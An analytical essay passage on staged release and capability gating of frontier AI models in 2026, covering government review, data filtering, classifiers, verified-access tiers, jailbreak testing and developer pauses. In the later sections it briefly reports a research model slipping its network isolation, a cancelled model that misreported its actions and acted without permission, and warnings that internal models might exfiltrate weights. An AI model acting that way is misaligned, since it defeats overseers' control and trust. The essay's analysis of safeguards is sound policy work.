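In the game, the lab alone chooses the head start. The US government began to take part in that choice in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI models. According to ABC News, the order lets the government examine these models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. Participation is voluntary, and officials were still working out the process when Sol's preview began.

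Thirty days would be more time than many outside evaluators get, but it is too short for a laboratory trial with human participants, and far too short for defenders to find the flaws a new model reveals, write patches and install them.

Before launching Sol, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and told it which partners would take part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days before the preview began. The administration approved the first customers. By late September, the administration had set up a voluntary vetting process, and Google gave it early access to Argon.

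The US government intervened on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the launch. Its order to suspend access arrived three days after Fable 5 became public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, but Anthropic understood it to be about a way around the safeguards.

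Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic got permission for a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days before the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Bringing back the version with fewer safeguards first makes sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted filters. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra filters, which passed some additional cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8.

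Developers of hosted models can therefore reverse a stage, but reversing a wider stage disrupts more users. If the government had raised its concern while Fable 5 had 20 customers, Anthropic could have contacted each of them. Instead, the order affected everyone who had started to build on the model. This is a good reason to review models before release, provided the reviewers look for the kind of weakness that led to the order.

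### Who chooses the first users?

Critics object that staged release gives only a few users a valuable tool. Early partners can secure their systems while everyone else remains exposed, and they may gain an advantage over competitors. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. By early June it had given about 200 organisations access, at most 0.1% of the number it expects to need it. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the process it had accepted for Sol.

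Anthropic answers that it chose organisations whose security matters to many others. It estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When a partner fixes a widely used program, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people without access to the model. Willison, who was not a partner, accepted this and called extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

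This answer works well for companies that maintain shared software. It works less well for a hospital that runs its own old system, because nobody else will find the flaws in it. It also doesn't address the commercial advantage of early access, since a model that is good at security is usually also good at programming and other paid work. A developer can limit that advantage by giving early access only for security work. Google's programme partly does this by restricting access to approved teams within each organisation.

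The objection to political discretion is harder to answer. Officials who approve customers one by one, or can withdraw a model without giving detailed reasons, could favour companies they like. ABC News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has had a more contentious relationship with the Trump administration than OpenAI. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war. These facts do not prove that the order against Fable 5 was retaliation, but the government did not publish the evidence outsiders would need to rule it out. Alex Stamos said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had any factual basis.

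The government's supporters can reply that the danger was real. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Amodei for alarming Washington about Mythos but conceded "some truth" in the warning. Officials may also have information about foreign hackers that they cannot make public. And a developer that profits from a release should not be the only judge of its safety.

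These are good reasons to have a reviewer outside the company, but they do not justify a review without published criteria. The government could state in advance which findings would delay a release, keep to its 30 days and give the developer written reasons. Any secret evidence could go to a court or to reviewers with security clearance. With published criteria, developers would know what to test before they applied, instead of having to guess as they did under the arrangements of June 2026. The review was also less voluntary than the executive order suggests. OpenAI went along with it for Sol two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's model off the market. The company openly disliked the process but considered cooperation the strongest path to a broad release.

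## Can a model be released without its dangerous capabilities?

With capability gating, a developer releases a model widely but withholds some of its capabilities from some or all users. People can then use the model for writing and programming even if the developer cannot rule out that it is dangerous at, say, hacking. Developers have five main ways to do this:

| Method | What it blocks | What honest users lose | If the weights are public |
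|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Knowledge the model never picks up | The same knowledge | Survives until somebody retrains the model |
| Training the model to refuse | Requests the model recognises as harmful | Answers to requests that look harmful | Users can remove it cheaply |
| Screening with classifiers | Requests and answers on restricted topics | Harmless requests close to those topics | Users can leave the classifiers out |
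| Limiting tools and autonomy | Harmful actions in the outside world | Long unsupervised work | Users can add their own tools |
| Verifying users | Strangers' access to restricted functions | Time, privacy and sometimes eligibility | Anyone can download the model |

### Filtering the training data

A model that never reads about a dangerous subject should know little about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, or 8 to 9 percent of all documents. A milder version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 percent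 of the computation needed for training.

The models then answered questions about harmless biology that is related to weapons. On the harder version of the test, which did not show the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not suffer. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, as an attacker with the weights could. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models in which the researchers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

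This resistance looks weaker when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had a suitable dataset and the skill to use it could undo the filter for less than $100 in computing time.

In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text. Developers typically publish the weights of such models. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and were trained with and without viral proteins in the data. Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations better. When viral proteins were filtered out, this improvement was only 36 percent of its usual size for viral proteins, but 99 percent for other proteins. The loss was large for the retrovirus family, but there was hardly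 any for the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on the missing sequences cost $47 to $79 and restored its ability to predict hidden parts of viral proteins.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried to raise this cost by suppressing a model's knowledge of a subject while training it on filtered text, with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as they did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the largest protein model, restoring its performance would still cost no more than about $1,600.

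All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and filtering may protect larger models better. Recovering the capability cost more in the larger protein models, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that removing individual tokens from the training data works better as models grow. But developers cannot yet rely on a filter to make a dangerous open model safe, and undoing the filter will get cheaper as computing does.

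A filter also fails if somebody gives the model the missing information. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage may not need the model. They also suggest that the developer of a hosted model could make use of this weakness by letting the model consult a restricted library when serving trusted users.

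Filtering is less attractive for hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) notes that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, so a model that had never learned to attack software would also be worse at defending it.

### Refusals, classifiers and limits on tools

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves the ability in place. According to Maiwald and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can make it usable again at negligible cost.

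Classifiers run alongside the model and can block requests. SC Media reported that Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Fable 5 have two stages. The first checks the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) for signs of misuse. A classifier then decides whether to block anything the first stage flagged. If it blocks a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice.

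Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a user who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless material. This buffer serves the same purpose as the gap between a target and a limit threshold for test scores, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

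The buffer mostly burdens honest users because few users are malicious. Anthropic reported at the launch that the safeguards interrupted less than 5 percent of sessions. If the figure was 5 percent and one session in a thousand was malicious, at least 98 percent of the interrupted sessions were harmless.

Limits on tools and autonomy restrict what a model can do after it has accepted a request. OpenAI encourages security customers to use a mode of its coding tool, Codex, in which an automatic reviewer checks any action that needs extra permissions and can block destructive ones. It also recommends sandboxes without access to the open internet. These limits help against both misuse and the model's own mistakes, but they do little to stop a user from carrying out an attack by hand using the model's answer.

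### OpenAI's tiers for security work

OpenAI relies heavily on checking who the user is. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. On the same day, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

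OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using a request to demonstrate a published software flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 refused. With access for verified defenders, the model wrote a working demonstration but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists such as authorised penetration testers, wrote the demonstration and ran it against a live website.

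In August the programme gained two new tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced security requests that a model completes at each level:

| Access in August 2026 | Intended users | What changes | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Everyone | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Most approved defenders | No screening by the system around the model | 2.0% |
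| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Approved vulnerability researchers and testers | A model trained to refuse less and do more | 95.0% |

The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. Daybreak Blue made almost no difference on this test, so nearly all of Sol's refusals on it must come from Sol's own training. Blue probably helps more with ordinary defensive work, which the test does not cover. The 1.5 percent does not measure how much misuse was blocked, because an honest tester and a criminal might send the same request.

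GPT-5.6-Cyber is also better than Sol at some specialised tasks. OpenAI therefore had to evaluate it separately, and placed it below the Critical threshold.

Individuals and organisations can apply for both tiers. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use, restricts it to approved purposes and requires legal attestations. Since 1 September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, which makes their accounts harder to take over. OpenAI tells Trusted Access applicants to use the approved workspace only for internal security work, not to run products for customers.

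### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models

Since the launch in June, Anthropic has narrowed the restrictions that separate Fable from Mythos. At launch, Fable handed almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that new classifiers had reduced these handoffs by about 85 percent in testing. Fable could now help people understand laboratory results or study biology, but it still could not help with virology, toxicology or molecule design.

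Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a similar change in cybersecurity. The new version is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but a weaker model handles penetration testing and exploit writing. Anthropic expected about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session in its coding tool. Part of this reduction came from allowing a previously blocked task rather than from more accurate classifiers. Both percentages are relative to the previous safeguards, so neither measures the share of remaining interruptions that are mistaken.

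Professionals who need more can apply for an exemption. The current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out three tiers:

| Tier | What it unlocks | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
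| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID. Organisations applying for the Red Team tier must confirm that they run background checks and control their own devices, and show evidence of their security work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the Specialized tier. Anthropic forbids uses such as extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data in every tier.

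A separate programme for the life sciences gives approved professionals safeguards suited to biological research, and leaves the other restrictions in place.

### A different claim to prove

A developer that releases a model without gates has to show that the model cannot do dangerous things. If the model is gated, the developer has to show instead that nothing users might try will get it to do them. Anthropic made the second kind of argument for Fable 5. It accepted that the model could cause serious damage without safeguards, but argued that users could not get it to do so.

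The evidence for this second claim has the same weakness as a capability evaluation, because the failure of some attacks does not show that others will fail. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. In another test, Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful cyber requests, even when testers used 30 publicly known techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

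If every hour of testing had the same chance of success, 1,000 hours without a success would give a 95 percent upper bound of 3 successes per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 people who each tried for an hour could find 30 jailbreaks. Hours of testing are not equal, however, and the institute's progress suggests that the most skilled testers achieve far more in an hour than the average tester. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect attackers before they do much damage.

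The claim also depends on the capabilities of the weaker model that answers the blocked questions. If Opus 4.8 could give dangerous help, sending it those questions would not make anyone safer, so Anthropic still needs to evaluate the weaker model's capabilities. By August, Anthropic was sending Fable's biology questions to Opus 5 instead, so the evaluation results for Opus 4.8 no longer covered them.

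The safety of verified tiers also depends on who uses them. An identity check can confirm applicants' identities but not their intentions, and a thief may take over an honest user's account. Security keys and limits on the number of users reduce this danger, but testing the classifiers provides no evidence about it.

The invented example set the limit at 100 on the assumption that the company knew how well its safeguards worked. Suppose instead that the company estimates the limit from safeguard tests, with a standard error of 5. If this error is independent of the error in the capability estimate, the combined standard error is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, with good capability data, and √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2, with sparse data. The room left below the limit shrinks from 11.8 points to 8.4 with good data and from 3.5 to 1.6 with sparse data. A full release required at least 10 points, so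 the company would have to restrict the model even with good capability data.

Gates can also reduce the evidence outsiders collect about capabilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused flagged test questions when evaluators used the API. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered them instead, and Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log. An evaluator who missed the switch would have credited Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

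Hidden restrictions are worse still, because outsiders cannot distinguish them from a lack of ability. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's original plan to weaken some of Fable 5's help with AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Two days after the launch, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* objected to the secrecy and reported that Anthropic had switched to a classifier like those it used for other subjects.

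### How quickly safeguard evidence ages

The evidence for Fable 5's safeguards was in dispute within three days of the launch. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and issued the order on foreign nationals' access that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

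Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work inside the buffer. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the demonstration. This is the developer's own account. A new way around a gate shows that the old test results were incomplete, but how dangerous it is depends on what it unlocks.

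Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but this result is little evidence of how well it would block other techniques. The new classifier interrupted more harmless programming work, so the earlier figure for interrupted sessions was also out of date.

Safeguard changes that please customers also make earlier test evidence out of date. When Anthropic made its biology classifiers more precise in August, the June tests had covered only the older version. Anthropic checked that the new classifiers still generally caught dangerous requests. A developer that adjusts its classifiers every few weeks has to repeat such checks each time, even though the model has not changed.

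Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Under the draft, seriousness depends on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others can find it. The first and last of these can change without any new research on the model, because other tools may catch up with what the technique unlocks, making it less serious, or somebody may post it online, making it more serious.

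Suppose the limit in the invented example would be 70 without safeguards. A universal jailbreak would lower the limit from 100 to 70 in a day, leaving the model's measured ability of 80 above it. Better outside tools add one point a month, so they would take 20 months to raise the estimate of the model's ability from 80 to the original limit of 100.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists possible responses to a new threat when a model is hosted: stricter blocking, lower usage quotas, renewed identity checks and removal of access. Evidence about safeguards that soon goes out of date can therefore support releasing a hosted model if the developer also watches for attacks and can react within hours, but it cannot support publishing the weights.

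### The burden on honest users

Security researchers complain that gates block their legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. The problem was worse for biologists with Fable 5, which Anthropic acknowledged was not yet usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic answers that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. That is a good reason to release the model to the many customers who never ask about biology, but it offers biologists little beyond the promise of an access programme. OpenAI concedes that no system can guarantee the prevention of misuse without severely affecting defensive work, so any safeguard that blocks much will also wrongly refuse some legitimate requests.

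Identity checks have drawbacks of their own. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton compares them to the checks banks must run on customers and notes that they rule out offensive security research from an anonymous account.

They also favour large organisations. A company applying for Anthropic's Red Team tier can support its application with its annual report or a recognised security certificate. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been in business for a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. Freelance testers cannot apply. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also warned that it might turn away organisations because of the legal environment they work in, and that it was more cautious with those that mainly serve the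 military, intelligence agencies or police.

Both companies have tried to reach smaller defenders. Anthropic opened its lowest tier to independent researchers and volunteer software maintainers, and promised $35 million in credits for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI argues against confining such models to a few partners, and plans to reach small hospitals and water utilities through the security firms that already serve them. OpenAI also lets individuals apply for its most permissive tier, which suggests that Anthropic could find a way to assess freelancers.

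Stricter checks for more dangerous functions are reasonable, because a stolen account with Red Team access could do far more damage than an ordinary one. But the companies could make the burden easier to judge by publishing how many individuals and small firms apply to each tier, how many they accept, and how often approved users are still refused.

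## When is it worth waiting for better evidence?

A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can release it now or keep testing. Further testing helps with this decision only if the result could change it. If the developer would release the model whatever the test showed, testing would delay the release without improving the decision. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much learning something first is expected to improve a decision.

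### An invented case

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its new model would cause a loss of 1,000, in arbitrary units. This example is separate from the earlier one with a capability score of 80. The model is useful enough that the company would release it on the present evidence, despite the expected loss of 50.

The company could first run a two-month test, and the delay would cause a loss of 20. The test would catch 80 percent of dangerous models, and the company would fix those before releasing them. The test would also wrongly flag 10 percent of safe models, and each false alarm would cause a loss of 60 through unnecessary work and further delay.

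| Invented case | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss averted | 5% × 80% × 1,000 | +40 |
| Delay | | −20 |
| False alarms | 95% × 10% × 60 | −5.7 |
| Net gain from testing | | +14.3 |

About 70 percent of the alarms would be false, because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones. The company should still act on every alarm. A model that triggers one has about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, so releasing it unchanged would bring an expected loss of nearly 300, compared with a loss of 60 from a false alarm.

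If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 1.2 percent. A second test of the same kind is worth another two months' delay only when that chance is above about 3.2 percent, even if the two tests' errors are independent. The company should therefore release the model, although it cannot be certain that the model is safe.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends as much on the quality of the test as on the size of the danger. A test that caught only half of the dangerous models would prevent a loss of 25, but waiting for it would cause a loss of 25.7. A company that waits two months for a test with weak elicitation may therefore be worse off for waiting.

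### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The calculation assumes that a dangerous model causes its full loss once released, but the developer of a hosted model may be able to withdraw it before the full loss occurs. Suppose monitoring would let the company stop the harm after a loss of 400. The test would then avert an expected loss of only 16, which is less than the loss from the delay, so the company would do better to release the model and monitor it closely.

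If the company published the weights instead, it could not withdraw them, and the test would again avert 40. The same evidence can therefore justify offering a hosted model now but waiting to publish its weights. A company that waits can still publish in two months, and economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open "option value".

Hosting preserves this option only if harm develops slowly enough for the developer to notice and react. If a user has already made a dangerous virus with a model's help, closing their account does not stop the virus from spreading.

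Delay can also do permanent harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he recalls that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, some patients will die because a useful model came out late. However, people usually lose at most about two months of a model's benefits from a two-month delay, while a catastrophe could do far more harm. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the possible harm is both very large and permanent.

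### What the calculation leaves out

The invented case counts costs and benefits to everyone, but a company bears only some of them. If it expected to pay for only a tenth of the loss, the test would save it 4 and cost it more than 25, so it would skip a test that is worthwhile for society. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argues that some expected damage from training AI is acceptable if the developer can easily afford to pay for it and does. That condition fails for damage without a clear limit, because no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

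Delaying a release does not remove the danger from a model that already exists. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that a model in internal use could sabotage research or copy its weights out of the company, and that these risks could arise even during training. Employees may use the model throughout the two-month wait, and the test itself can cause harm, as several tests did in 2026. A complete calculation would subtract the risks of internal use and testing from the value of waiting.

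The calculation also omits some benefits of waiting. Testers may learn things that help them evaluate the next model, and the company can use the time to improve its safeguards. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei considers slower progress worthwhile only if companies use the time this way.

The 5 percent figure is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody has a record of many similar models to estimate it from. At 3 percent, testing would lose 1.8, and at 10 percent it would gain 54.6. The company could easily choose a figure that gives the answer it wants. It would do better to calculate the break-even probability, here 3.2 percent, and ask people with no stake in the release whether the danger is more likely than that.

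### If a rival will release a similar model anyway

Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model without testing it, and half the harm would happen anyway because attackers would use the rival's model. The company's test would then avert an expected loss of only 20, but its costs would still be 25.7, for a net loss of 5.7. Testing stops being worthwhile once more than about 36 percent of the harm would happen anyway.

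The company could improve this result by preparing earlier. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers manage risks before the final training run, when this is less burdensome. If earlier preparation reduced the loss from the delay from 20 to 10, testing would produce a gain of 4.3 even with the rival's release.

A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds, given what other developers are doing. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3 of its policy drops that promise because the total danger depends on several developers. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It accepts that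 this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by marginal risk. If it does so when the danger from the whole industry is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic has promised to admit when a model poses a significant danger in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

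The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve these reports. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also explicitly approve the report. This makes the marginal risk argument harder to use casually, but every approver is part of Anthropic's own governance.

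OpenAI introduced a narrower provision in April 2025. It "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025), but only if the overall level of risk does not increase, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's provisions do not require a competitor to release such a system first.

### Can every developer make the same excuse?

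Fortune reported criticism of OpenAI's clause and consulted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The main objection to marginal-risk arguments is that every developer can excuse its own release by pointing to other developers' releases.

The invented case shows how this could happen even if both companies calculate honestly. Suppose releasing either company's model alone would cause a loss of 1,000, and releasing both would cause a loss of 1,500 rather than 2,000, because many of the same victims would be attacked whichever model was released. Suppose also that the models are similar enough that both are dangerous or neither is, and that tests of them would give the same result.

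| What the rival does (invented case) | Net gain from the company's own test |
|---|---|
| Releases without testing | −5.7 |
| Tests as well | +14.3 |

If each company expects the other to release without testing, neither will test. But the combined result would be 8.6 better if both tested than if neither did. Each company's calculation is correct given what it expects of the other, yet both end up with the worse outcome. A company that argues from marginal risk treats its rival's release as unavoidable, when the rival may be releasing for the same reason.

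A conditional promise could help, since each company gains from testing if the other tests too. Anthropic has made three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two concern models that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed.
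- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not require a delay when Anthropic has a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation that the marginal-risk argument addresses. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. It also expects to often lack the information to tell whether a promise applies. Such promises would be easier to keep if someone all the companies trusted could check what each was doing.

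### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI stopped or slowed its work several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it paused use of its most advanced models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. In August, it paused some internal work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the Astra pause might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

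On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs about how the models behaved. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computation used by the monitored models.

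Another pause followed in September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to get past its network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The pause gave the company time to repair its defences, but it produced no new test results on those models because evaluations had stopped too. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop further model output in a research run within 35 seconds of an order, which should make later mistakes easier to contain.

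InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said pausing training and evaluation had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI was in much the same position as a company in the invented case when it tests without knowing what its rival will do.

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models affected by the training pause. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and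 services even when that might be unsafe.

Waiting for tests is worthwhile only if they change the decision, as they did here. But OpenAI probably gave up little by acting on them. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and OpenAI planned to train further models from the same base. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the cancellation part of the "normal course" of business because the cancelled model would not have been good for users. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers badly wanted.

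According to Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic postponed an earlier stage, the pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

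He called six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The decision therefore took staff away from other work, in addition to the weeks lost.

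| Decision in 2026 | Length | Cost stated by the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Great cost and delays from the wider security work |
| OpenAI holds back its largest reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | As above |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | 11 days | Competitive disadvantage |
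| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent | None |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A substantial delay in a close race |

Most of these decisions were about making development safer, and only some were about collecting evidence for a release. If a developer pauses before training rather than before release, there is no model yet that could escape or be stolen, or that the developer might be tempted to release because it has already paid for it. But the developer also has no finished model to test, so it must rely on evidence from smaller training runs and earlier models.

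After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new Opus or Mythos model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released another upgrade or somebody caught up with Opus 5.5. That would have been the kind of conditional pause that helps in the two-company case. Because of legal concerns, thezvi did not ask Anthropic to announce the pause. Competition law can make companies wary of agreeing to slow down, and NDTV Profit reports that Amodei wants governments to consider limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

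### Imperfect practices now, or a safety case first?

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, argues that developers should adopt imperfect safety practices early and revise them often. In his view, waiting for a mature science of AI risk would leave companies with no useful practices while their models kept improving. By using a practice, they also learn things they could not have worked out beforehand. For example, before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. After the break-in, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as Sol.

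The same example can support the opposite view, that a developer should have to make a safety case showing its precautions are adequate before a run begins. OpenAI learned that its monitoring was too narrow partly because its models had broken into another company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A developer that has to write down its argument may notice a missing precaution before an accident reveals it.

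OpenAI moved towards this approach on 29 September by publishing guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the guidelines, a developer should submit a structured safety argument before training begins. Several senior managers, such as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review it, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should also be accountable for the argument and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.

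According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are so hard to write for AI. If they were already compulsory, OpenAI probably could not train its next model. Some people would consider that the right outcome, while others would object that it would leave AI development to those who had made no such promise.

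thezvi judged that OpenAI's list would be a large improvement if the company carried it out in full, but that it would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One proposed addition was to count a model's attempt at forbidden behaviour as an incident even when a safeguard prevented it. This would give developers more evidence, because attempts are more common than successes.

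A company can use frequent revision to relax rules that have become inconvenient. Anthropic, for example, lengthened and then dropped the interval between its comprehensive tests, although it gave reasons for each change. A published log of changes, such as Anthropic's, lets outsiders see which rules a company has relaxed, but does not prevent the company from relaxing them.

Karnofsky's approach works best when mistakes are small enough to learn from. A developer can adjust the filters on a hosted model every few weeks and correct an error the next day. It has much less room for trial and error when publishing weights or training a model that might escape its controls, so the argument for requiring a safety case first is stronger. Even a partial safety case is useful then, provided its reviewers can refuse to go ahead.

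### Who decides, and who checks the decision?

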